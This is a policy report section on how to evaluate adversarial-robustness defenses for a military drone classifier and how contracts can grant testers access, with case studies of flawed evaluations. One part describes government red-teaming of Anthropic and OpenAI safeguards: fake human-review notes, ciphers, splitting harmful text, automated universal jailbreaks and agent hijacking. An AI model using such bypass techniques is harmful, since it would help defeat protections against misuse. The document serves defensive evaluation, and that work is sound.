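*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes Sabre, a defense whose reported performance depended on a single line of code. Much like the drone's defense, Sabre (unrelated to DARPA's SABER program) cleans an image and passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on small color photographs from 29% to 11%, and a leading security conference accepted their paper.

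They described the cleaning step $p$ as fully differentiable, so an attack could have used its exact gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(p(x))=J_p(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=p(x)}.$$

Here $J_p$ describes how each pixel of the cleaned image changes with each pixel of the original. But the test code wrapped the cleaning step in BPDA, the method testers use when a step has no usable slope. The wrapper replaced $J_p$ with the identity, as if cleaning changed nothing, which is a poor substitute when the real slope is available. For example, if a cleaning step inverted an image's brightness, the identity would send the attack in exactly the wrong direction.

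Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and to zero when he raised the number of steps from 7 to 100. Accuracy on the color photographs also fell to zero. Adding BPDA had hidden the defense's failure, though it sounded like a reasonable precaution. Diallo and Patras explained that they had added it only to make sure the code was differentiable, whatever the technical details.

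They accepted that the attack worked and revised the defense three times. Carlini broke each revision with another tiny change:

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA in place of a usable gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | A custom rounding function whose slope pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA around the rounding | 0% on color photographs, 79% on digits |
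| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels, with zero slope | Switched off the rounding during the attack and restored it for scoring | 0%, down from 90% |
| Third revision | Attack steps that raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

The 79% means that attacks on Sabre succeeded 21% of the time. In earlier work, attacks succeeded only 13% of the time against a defense that used just one part of Sabre, rounding images of digits to pure black and white. For the color-photograph result on the first revision, Carlini trained the model himself with the designers' code because they hadn't yet supplied one.

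A careful reader could have seen that something was wrong without any code. The paper reported 92.66% accuracy on digits when the attacker could change each pixel by half its range. That is enough to turn every image a uniform gray, so no model should do better than guessing. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under a 20-step attack. A 100-step attack also did worse than a single-step attack. Carlini gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, a published checklist and images from the paper, and it identified the first two problems. A program office with no specialist on staff could screen a contractor's report the same way.

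Finding the cause required access to the code, because the paper didn't reveal that it was BPDA. The paper's results were suspicious, but they weren't enough to determine whether the true accuracy was 60% or zero. Testers who could only query the model might have broken it with a gradient-free attack, which the designers hadn't tried, but they would still have had trouble telling the contractor what to fix.

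Sabre also shows why the contract should define "adaptive." The paper called the defense robust to adaptive attacks. Its designers later explained that they had meant running several existing attacks and taking the most effective one for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. A contractor could promise the drone program an "adaptive" test and, in good faith, deliver a static one.

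It should also tie each score to a particular version of the software. Diallo and Patras once told Carlini that the rounding was a necessary part of the original defense, and another time that the version without rounding matched the original experiments. When he ran the version without rounding, it didn't reproduce the published result.

### DEEPSEC

An outside evaluator can make similar mistakes. Ling and colleagues built DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, by writing their own versions of published methods. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found at least one significant flaw in each of the five implementations he studied. For instance, Ling and colleagues reported that a simple one-step attack succeeded 30.4% of the time on digits, but Carlini's own version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model.

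The design of the comparison was a bigger problem. Ling and colleagues built their adversarial examples against undefended models and then replayed them on the defended ones. This was a transfer attack that made no use of the defenses' internals, although they called it a white-box test.

They also averaged each defense's results over many attacks, although an enemy would choose the best one. Let $s_{ia}$ be 1 if the model still labels photograph $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

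$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_a s_{ia}\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_i s_{ia}\;\le\;\frac1{|A|}\sum_a\frac1n\sum_i s_{ia}.$$

A tester should report worst-case accuracy rather than the average across attacks. If three attacks on the drone classifier leave 90%, 85% and 5% accuracy, the average is 60%, but the worst-case accuracy is at most 5%. A contractor could raise its average by adding more weak attacks.

Small denominators also misled readers. DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for a one-step attack against one defense, but only 16.3% for the stronger, multi-step version. The one-step attack had about 52 successes on just 134 images, all of which had already fooled the undefended model, while the multi-step attack had 163 successes on 1,000 images.

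Most of this was visible without the code. The published tables showed the averages, success rates well below those in earlier work, and an attack that did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Carlini needed the software to confirm the 66% and to measure how much the results varied. He ran the original one-step attack 16 times, and its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. That variation was large enough to make many of DEEPSEC's comparisons meaningless.

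### Checks on the strength of an attack

The easiest things for a government reader to request are graphs of accuracy against the number of attack steps and against the perturbation budget. Accuracy should level off well before the last step and fall to the level of guessing when the budget is large enough. In Sabre's published figures, accuracy did not fall to that level.

The reader should also ask for a transfer attack and a black-box attack, the usual comparisons for detecting masking. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, automatically flags results when a black-box attack does better. But a defense that withstands transfer attacks may still be weak. Pintor and colleagues found that transfer attacks left one defense based on JPEG compression with between 51% and 74% accuracy. An attack that accounted for the compression left it with about 1%.

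Pintor and colleagues turned six common failures into measurements that a program can make automatically:

| Failure | Warning sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable gradient | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | Averaging with EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack fooled the model partway through but returned a later image that didn't | Keep the best image found |
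| Attack stopped early | The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack ignored the defense | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include every part of the defense |
| Attack got stuck | It fails even with no limit on changes | A different loss function |

For early stopping, they track $\hat L^{(j)}$, the lowest loss the attack has reached by step $j$ of $n$. (In their setup, a lower loss means the attack is closer to success.) The warning appears when

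$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_j\hat L^{(j)}-\min_j\hat L^{(j)}}\ge 1\%.$$

If the loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over the whole attack, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, then $D$ is $0.2/4.0$, or 5%. The contractor should run the attack longer.

Pintor and colleagues applied these checks to seven published defenses, using 100 images for each. The defenses had kept between 32% and 95% accuracy in the original tests, but none kept more than 9% after the team followed the warnings and fixed the attacks. One defense kept 99% accuracy against a popular ready-made attack with one loss function and zero with another. A contractor who ran only the first version could have reported near-perfect robustness. The checks raised no warnings on two tests that were already sound, including one of an adversarially trained model that kept 48% accuracy.

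The contractor can supply most of the necessary data without handing over code or parameters. For each photograph, it would record the loss, the label and the size of the gradient at every step, along with the results of the unlimited attack. The government would have to trust the records, but it could calculate the warnings itself.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed a more demanding check, which Zhang and colleagues later used on the defense with noisy copies. The tester plants a weakness in the model and sees whether the attack finds it. For each test image, he creates many slightly altered copies well inside the budget and at least one at its edge. He then replaces the network's last layer, leaving the rest unchanged, and trains the new layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another.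 Once the new layer separates them perfectly, each edge copy is a known adversarial example, and he runs the contractor's attack on the modified model.

An attack passes the test if it finds the planted weakness on at least 95% of images. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed. In one of these, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to code that let some of the model's internal statistics shift during the attack. They froze the statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed with a perfect score, and the defense's accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

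Detectors need an additional check, because an attack that doesn't account for the detector might still find a planted weakness. The tester reverses the goal and uses the attack to look for an altered image that the detector catches. The original attack on one detector scored 26% on the regular check and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

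Passing the planted-weakness check doesn't prove much by itself. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as a necessary condition for a good test, and two flawed evaluations passed. One had attacked whatever label the model gave instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check couldn't detect this because the modified model starts out labeling every input correctly. For the other, the check was too easy, and random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

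The contractor can adjust the difficulty, so it should report the success rate of random guessing next to its own. A 96% score means little if guessing scores 90%. A failing score doesn't show whether the defense is weak or strong. Four later attacks failed the check even though they had broken the defenses they targeted.

Pintor and colleagues likewise warn that a stronger attack may still exist even when none of the indicators shows a problem. A program manager also can't learn from any check on the attack whether the contractor tested the version it delivered, or whether small pixel changes resemble the changes an enemy will make to a tank.

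### What contractors do well

The contractor's engineers know the system and can repair it quickly. Sabre's designers released two revisions within a month of the first public version of Carlini's paper. Government testers might spend that long getting the software to run. But the repairs didn't work, so speed is useful only if someone else attacks the new version. Still, a program can't wait for an outside team every time an engineer wants to try an idea.

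The government also has trouble hiring people to do this work. DOT&E acknowledges that it competes with companies like Google and Amazon for software experts. Even getting existing data can be slow. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), an article on a GAO report, describes Air Force officials who struggled to get data on the T-7A training jet in time and to transfer large files under cybersecurity rules.

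Contractor tests would be more useful if the government told contractors more about the threat. The acting Director argued that tests at every stage give better results when they use realistic conditions and real threat information. For the drone, the program office could give the contractor examples of the camouflage and painted patterns it expects the enemy to use.

Testers can also treat favorable and unfavorable results differently. If the contractor reports that its own attack reduced the drone classifier's accuracy to 41%, testers have little reason to suspect exaggeration and can spend their time looking for a worse failure. If it reports 74%, they should look closely at the attack.

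### Fewer people to check the results

DOT&E now has fewer people to do that. When Hegseth ordered the 2025 cuts, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense. The order reduced the number to 30. Hegseth said the office was doing redundant work that the law didn't require, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

The office has since recovered slightly, to 45 authorized positions in January 2026 by GAO's count. The program that assesses cybersecurity fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9, while the group covering land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. Scanlon reports that the office eliminated its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which seems a likely place for expertise on AI. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173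 in 2025, though some programs left because they had finished testing or the department had canceled them. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but didn't identify a case where this had happened.

The dispute continued into the second half of 2026. By May, DOT&E had missed a deadline to report to Congress on the effects of the cuts, and in June it was analyzing its workload. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the department wasn't meeting this requirement and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts.

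They also objected that DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the removal, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted online the copies it collected. The reports document an earlier dispute over whether vendors would let the government test their products independently.

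### The cloud vendors

The Defense Department stores classified data on commercial cloud services. In its report for fiscal 2021, DOT&E found that the department's contracts didn't allow it to assess the security of vendor-owned infrastructure. DOT&E called for current and future contracts to provide for independent tests that imitate real threats. Nextgov's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022) reported that this meant renegotiating existing contracts. A year later, DOT&E repeated the finding and said limited access kept the department from fully assessing the clouds or the missions that relied on them.

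The department could use the product and read the vendor's assurances, but it couldn't send its own attackers to check them. A program office is in much the same position when its contract gives it no access to the drone's defense.

The terms had improved by the fiscal 2023 report. DOT&E noted that the department's new Joint Warfighting Commercial Cloud contracts and recent legislation both required realistic attacks by government red teams on the vendors' infrastructure. The vendors seem to have been willing. GovCIO Media's *Companies Awarded JWCC Contract are ‘Receptive’ to Red Teaming Their Side* describes a separate experiment in which the National Security Agency set out to attack the security systems of four cloud providers, although the contract didn't require these tests.

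A right to test didn't guarantee routine testing. In the same fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E still urged the department's organizations to work with vendors to make sure these assessments happened regularly, and in early 2025 the acting Director still listed testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

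## Ways to give testers access while protecting the vendor's secrets

The cloud contracts eventually allowed government testers to attack, but a right to test doesn't determine how much the testers may see. For a defended model, the program office and the contractor can choose among several options between query-only access and handing over every file. Some of these allow a white-box attack without anyone outside the company reading the code.

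### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. It is written for outside evaluators who check whether the most capable general-purpose models could help someone do serious harm, such as through a cyberattack. The levels therefore fit an image classifier only loosely, and the last column below adapts them to the drone.

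| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them about safeguards | Rough equivalent for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Submit inputs and read outputs; switch safety filters on and off; try versions without safety training | Which safeguards exist, how the filters are built and how well they perform | Photographs in, labels out, with a switch for the cleaning step and the detector |
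| AL2 | Also see output probabilities and the filters' responses; train the model further on their own data | Also the settings used in operation | Confidence scores, the detector's score and the noise settings |
| AL3 | Also see gradients and internal activity; run the filters separately | Also filter thresholds, safety training data and full internal test reports | Gradients, each processing step by itself, the threshold and the contractor's attack logs |

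Even AL1 offers more than ordinary query access. If testers can switch off the drone's cleaning step, they can build transfer attacks on the bare classifier.

Charnock and colleagues count time as part of access. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AL3 gives them longer. Real tests are often shorter. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra documents are of little use in a test that short, because evaluators don't have time to read them. Deeper access to the model can make up for some of the lost time. Documents can't replace that access, because some flaws are very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who knows all the training data.

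### Queries only

Testers with query-only access can run label-only attacks and transfer attacks built on public models. The vendor keeps its code, parameters and training data secret, and reveals only what a patient attacker could infer from the labels.

Besides weak attacks, query limits are a common problem. Testers need about 1,000 photographs to estimate accuracy to within 3 percentage points. If an attack uses 1,000 queries per photograph, the test takes a million queries. A contractor that allows only 10,000 queries a day makes the test last 100 days, perhaps unintentionally. Removing the limit reveals nothing about the design, so testers should ask for that first.

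### Scores and gradients through an interface

The contractor can also keep the model on its own server and let testers request scores or gradients over a network connection. If the interface returns gradients, testers can get one with a single query. If it returns only scores, the simplest way to estimate a gradient is to slightly change each color value in turn, which takes 30,001 queries for a photograph with 30,000 values. More sophisticated methods need far fewer queries but are less accurate.

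For the drone, the interface could consist of two functions. The first returns the photograph after cleaning, $g(x)$. The second returns $G(u)$, the gradient of the bare classifier's error at any photograph $u$ the testers submit. If cleaning doesn't change the photograph's size, these are enough for a complete BPDA attack:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big[x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,G(g(x_k))\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ limits each pixel's total change to what the test allows. The testers never see the code or the parameters. If the cleaning step is random, they call both functions many times per round and average the gradients. An interface that returned only the gradient through the whole system would be nearly useless, because the rounding would make that gradient zero.

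Gradients do reveal information about the model. The toy classifier described earlier computes its score as $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$, so its gradient is $\nabla s=w$, and a single gradient query returns all 100 weights. A deep network isn't one linear formula, but Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients make it easier to reverse engineer a model, and they cite research that recovered internal parameters.

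Scores can also reveal a vendor's secrets. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal list $h$ of $d$ numbers by a table $W$ to get one score for each word or word fragment, $z=Wh$. At most $d$ of the score lists a tester collects can be independent of one another, so he can count the independent ones to learn $d$, which reveals something about the model's size. The drone classifier is less exposed because it has only three labels, so its scores can't reveal an internal width greater than three.

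Testers also have to trust that the interface works. An honest bug could return the wrong slope, as in Sabre's test code. They can check the slope with a small step $h$ in a random direction $v$, writing $\ell$ for the classifier's error:

$$\frac{\ell(u+hv)-\ell(u-hv)}{2h}\approx G(u)\cdot v.$$

If the two sides disagree in many of twenty directions, something is probably wrong with the interface. The testers should also run the same photographs through the interface and through a delivered drone to check that both contain the same model.

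Testing through an interface exposes the testers' own secrets to the contractor. The contractor's server receives every photograph they submit, which may include classified pictures of enemy camouflage. The contractor could also tune its next version to resist the attack it has just seen.

### Reading the code on site

Testers can also read the source code in a room at the contractor's office and leave without a copy. They learn the rounding interval, the range of the noise and the threshold, which they can use in an attack that needs only labels, though reading alone doesn't produce an accuracy figure. Given how much the attackers in Sitawarin and colleagues' paper gained from knowing about one resizing step, a few days of reading might help more than months of extra queries.

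A reading room protects the parameters well, since nobody can memorize millions of numbers, but a good engineer will remember how the cleaning step works after seeing it once. An interface does roughly the opposite, protecting the method better than the parameters. A contractor whose main secret is its method should therefore prefer the interface, while one that mostly worries about copies of its trained model may prefer the reading room.

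Testers usually learn what they need to know only after an attack stalls, so the agreement should allow return visits. It should also state that testers may take notes about weaknesses out of the building, so that the program office, unlike TETRA's users, learns about them.

### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted while in use and can prove which program it is running. The contractor loads the model, the testers load their attack and photographs, and only agreed results come out. In principle, the testers can run the strongest attacks without seeing the model's parameters or revealing their photographs to the contractor.

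In practice, working through an enclave makes it harder to develop an attack. If the enclave released only a final accuracy figure, testers couldn't make the kind of plots that led Zhang and colleagues to a defense's weak point. If it released everything testers asked for, it would leak as much as an interface. The vendor and testers could compromise, for example by releasing summary plots but no raw gradients. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. A long attack on a diffusion purifier would be hard to run in an enclave for that reason.

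A simpler version is an isolated computer in a locked room. The contractor brings the model on an encrypted drive, the testers bring their attack, and both sides watch the contractor erase the machine at the end. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for similar visits, including staff screening, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, a log of every file opened, and a ban on wireless connections. This setup may be all the program needs for a classifier that runs on a drone's small computer.

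### Escrow

In escrow, the contractor deposits a sealed copy of its code, parameters and training records with a neutral party, which releases it if an event named in the contract occurs. Software buyers use escrow mainly to protect themselves if a supplier goes out of business. Testers can't attack the deposited copy before its release, so escrow alone can't support an acceptance test.

An escrow deposit can be used later, for example if the contractor refuses to support a retest. The escrow agent can also record a cryptographic hash of the parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of a fielded drone's file doesn't match, the drone is running a different version from the one the contractor deposited. The usual weakness is that nobody has tested the deposit, so someone should build the software from it and check that it runs before sealing it.

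The codified version of *Part 227* of the defense purchasing rules (DFARS), which the 2026 deviation overrides for now, provides two related tools, contractor data repositories and deferred delivery. Under deferred delivery, the government can call for an item up to two years after accepting the main products. Unlike deferred ordering, this covers only items the contract named at the start.

### Full delivery

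With a full copy of the system, the government can try every kind of attack and, if the license allows, repeat the test when better attacks appear. The contractor can't easily take back that copy, whereas it could shut down an interface the day after acceptance. The contractor therefore relies mostly on legal protections, along with the test office's security.

A delivered copy also goes out of date. If the contractor retrains the classifier in March and the testers are still attacking January's parameters, their results apply to a model that is no longer in use. The contract should therefore require the contractor to deliver each version that goes into the field.

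### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers

In 2025, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's language models under voluntary agreements. These tests are the best-documented case of vendors opening their defenses to government testers, and Charnock and colleagues use them as examples of AL2.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards before release, and versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also received details of the safeguards' architecture, records of known vulnerabilities, and the policy on what the classifiers should block, down to specific prohibited requests.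 They could see the classifiers' scores during testing.

Having a range of versions let them build an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of defense in turn. A drone tester could likewise attack the bare classifier first, then adapt the attack to the cleaning step, the noise and the detector, adding one at a time.

The testers found that they could get harmful text past the classifiers by adding false notes that a human had reviewed it, by using ciphers, or by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works across many requests. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, but in one case it rebuilt its safeguard architecture because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

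OpenAI went further in giving testers access to the internals of its defenses. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance, and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that AISI could probe the others. AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering moderation, and an attack on the model alone would probably have missed these errors.

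CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, seems to have relied less on inside information. The team had early access to the product and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. But an attacker who combined them with a hijacking of the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

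Anthropic and OpenAI both say that access improved the tests. Anthropic writes that documentation helped the teams aim at promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses." OpenAI reports that the testers found failures that would have been much harder for malicious users without such access to find. AISI also says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that non-public tools and safeguard details benefited its work. But nobody ran a second team without the access, and the accounts don't give success rates with and without it. They are good evidence that testers can use this kind of information, but only weak evidence of how much it helps.

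Another point from OpenAI supports reporting two figures. By the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished. That protection works only where the company can monitor its users, so it wouldn't cover a captured drone.

Neither company's list includes trained parameters or gradients. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model of this kind. A program manager who asks for the drone classifier's parameters is asking for more than the leading AI companies were known to have given anyone.

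### Voluntary access can end

The American program grew on May 5, 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. Large companies have therefore already accepted classified testing, which the drone's contractor might oppose on principle.

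ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model on September 1 without giving Britain's AISI the usual early access, although similar American organizations had it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and the company didn't publicly explain why. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

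Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026) and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. By October 11 the administration had reportedly reversed itself, leaving the companies free to share models with AISI again (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

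The interruption was short, but AISI could do nothing about it. Its good relations with both companies and its record of useful findings gave it no right to access the next model. The Defense Department wouldn't face the same request because it isn't a foreign government, but it would still be unwise to rely on a contractor's goodwill, which could end after a change of ownership or a bad test result.

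Outsiders also know less than they did about how the American tests work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A contractor may reasonably want to know who else will see what it discloses, and a voluntary agreement with a changing organization gives it little assurance.

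### GARD and open defenses

DARPA took the opposite approach in an earlier program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which paid researchers to develop new defenses. Its manager, Bruce Draper, modeled it on cryptography. He argued that a technology improves when its developers let other people "take a run at things" (DARPA, 2021).

GARD's researchers released their tools publicly. Armory is a testbed that tests a defense against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study physical patches that fool object detectors. Such patches are closer to paint on a tank than changes to single pixels are. Google Research contributed "test dummies," which are deliberately broken defenses that people can use to practice finding flaws.

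Openness suited GARD because DARPA wanted ideas that many groups could build on. It suits a contractor less well, because the contractor has to earn back what it spent. But a program office can still use open tools to test a secret defense. It could require the contractor to package the drone classifier so that it runs in a public testbed, which would save the testers much of the work of getting unfamiliar code running. New testers could also train on the broken defenses before seeing any real secrets.

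The tools don't remove the need for disclosure. A library of known attacks, run unmodified, is a static test, and a contractor could tune its defense to a public library as easily as to any other list. DARPA's *GARD* says existing defenses tend to work only against particular attacks.

### Legal protection for the contractor

If government employees do the testing, the main criminal law is section 1905 of Title 18, the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The Act gives the company no compensation and no right to sue. It also generally doesn't cover the staff of outside firms. They can go to prison for up to ten years under a separate law on stealing trade secrets, but prosecutors have to prove that they meant to benefit someone other than the owner. Neither law does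 much about accidental disclosure, such as when a tester loses a laptop.

When outsiders get access, the main protection is a contract. Part 227 contains a standard use and nondisclosure agreement in which the recipient promises to use the material only for the stated government purpose. The contractor can directly sue a recipient who breaks this promise, even though the contractor didn't sign the agreement. Because the department rewrote Part 227 in 2026, the contracting officer should check which wording applies.

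Test offices often rely on outside experts, many of whom work for covered government support contractors. To qualify as one, a firm must have a contract whose main purpose is to give the government independent advice or technical help in overseeing a program. It can't be affiliated with the program's main contractor or that company's direct competitors. It must also protect the material, sign a nondisclosure agreement with the owner if asked, and not use what it learns to compete. A firm hired to attack the drone classifier for the program office could probably meet this definition, but a firm hired to build an improved version couldn't.

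Federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are another possibility. These nongovernment organizations do long-term research for an agency. Government-wide purchasing rules have long given them unusual access to government and company data. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private companies. They can also pay for technical specialists whom a test office has trouble hiring. The vendor may still want a separate nondisclosure agreement with the center.

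Competition is the hardest problem, because few people are good at breaking defenses and many of them work for companies that sell AI. Google supplied GARD's practice defenses and also sells AI to the government. A nondisclosure agreement can stop an expert from copying code, but it can't make her forget that a certain approach failed. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another.

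A program office can forbid its testers to design competing defenses for a year or two, although the best testers may then refuse the job. It can also have an outside expert write several attacks without seeing the defense, and have government employees adapt them to the code. The expert learns only whether each attack worked. This is slower and probably less effective than showing the expert the defense. It may still be better than a test by people who have seen the code but have never broken a defense.

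### Asking for bids at several levels of disclosure

The contractor's price for access depends heavily on when the government asks. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to get involved as early as the first requests for information, before a program formally exists, so that companies know what to expect. It adds that the government may have to pay only for collecting and keeping some items, such as records of how the model performed during development.

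The guidebook's suggestion of bids with different amounts of sharing can be turned into a calculation. Let $P$ be the price of a bid, $c$ the weekly cost of testing, and $w$ the number of weeks. Let $p$ be the chance that testers miss a serious weakness, and $L$ the cost of discovering it in the field. The expected total is

$$T=P+cw+pL.$$

Suppose a week of testing costs $60,000 and a missed weakness costs $5 million. The figures below are invented.

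| Access offered | Price | Weeks of testing | Chance of missing a weakness | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | $10.0 million | 12 | 30% | $12.22 million |
| Gradient interface and on-site reading | $10.5 million | 4 | 12% | $11.34 million |
| Full delivery | $12.0 million | 3 | 10% | $12.68 million |

With these figures, neither the lowest bid nor full delivery has the lowest total cost. Full delivery becomes the best option only if a missed weakness would cost more than $72 million, which might be true of a large fleet. The least reliable input is $p$, because nobody has good data on how often testers miss weaknesses at each level. The program office should try several values of $p$ and see whether the ranking changes.

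Bidders can also quote an absurdly high price for the level they want to avoid. Competition limits this somewhat. The government can help prevent it by buying the middle level at once and making full delivery a fixed-price option that it can use later if the first test raises doubts. The contractor then has to set that price while it still has competitors.

### If the contractor declines

The contract should state in advance what happens if a company refuses to allow anything beyond queries and the government still wants its product. Raising the required black-box score by a fixed margin is not safe, because the gap between black-box and white-box results varies widely between defenses. It can be close to zero for a sound defense and 80 points for one that masks its gradients. A program that needs 40% robust accuracy therefore can't safely ask for 67% in a black-box test just because the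 gap was 27 points for the last product.

It makes more sense to limit what the government accepts. A clause might read:

> The contractor may decline white-box testing by written notice before testing begins. For 60 business days, it will then give the testers unlimited queries, confidence scores and a version of the system without the defense. The government will report the result as black-box, with the number of queries and what the testers knew. If accuracy stays above the level of guessing when the testers may change images without limit, the contractor has not shown the required robustness. Until the system passes a white-box test, the government accepts it only for use on servers the government controls.

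The program's lawyers would have to adapt this, and it belongs in the request for bids, where every company can price it. Testers can check the condition about unlimited changes without seeing any code. The last sentence matters most for the drone, because a contractor that wants to sell 300 drones rather than a license for one server would have to decide whether keeping its secret is worth the lost sales.

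Part 227 also provides for warranties on software. The program office could ask the contractor to promise to repair the defense at its own expense, and pay for the retest, if anyone breaks it within the agreed limit on changes during the first two years. A contractor that believes in its defense shouldn't charge much for that promise, so the program manager could treat a high price as a sign of doubt even if she never saw the code.
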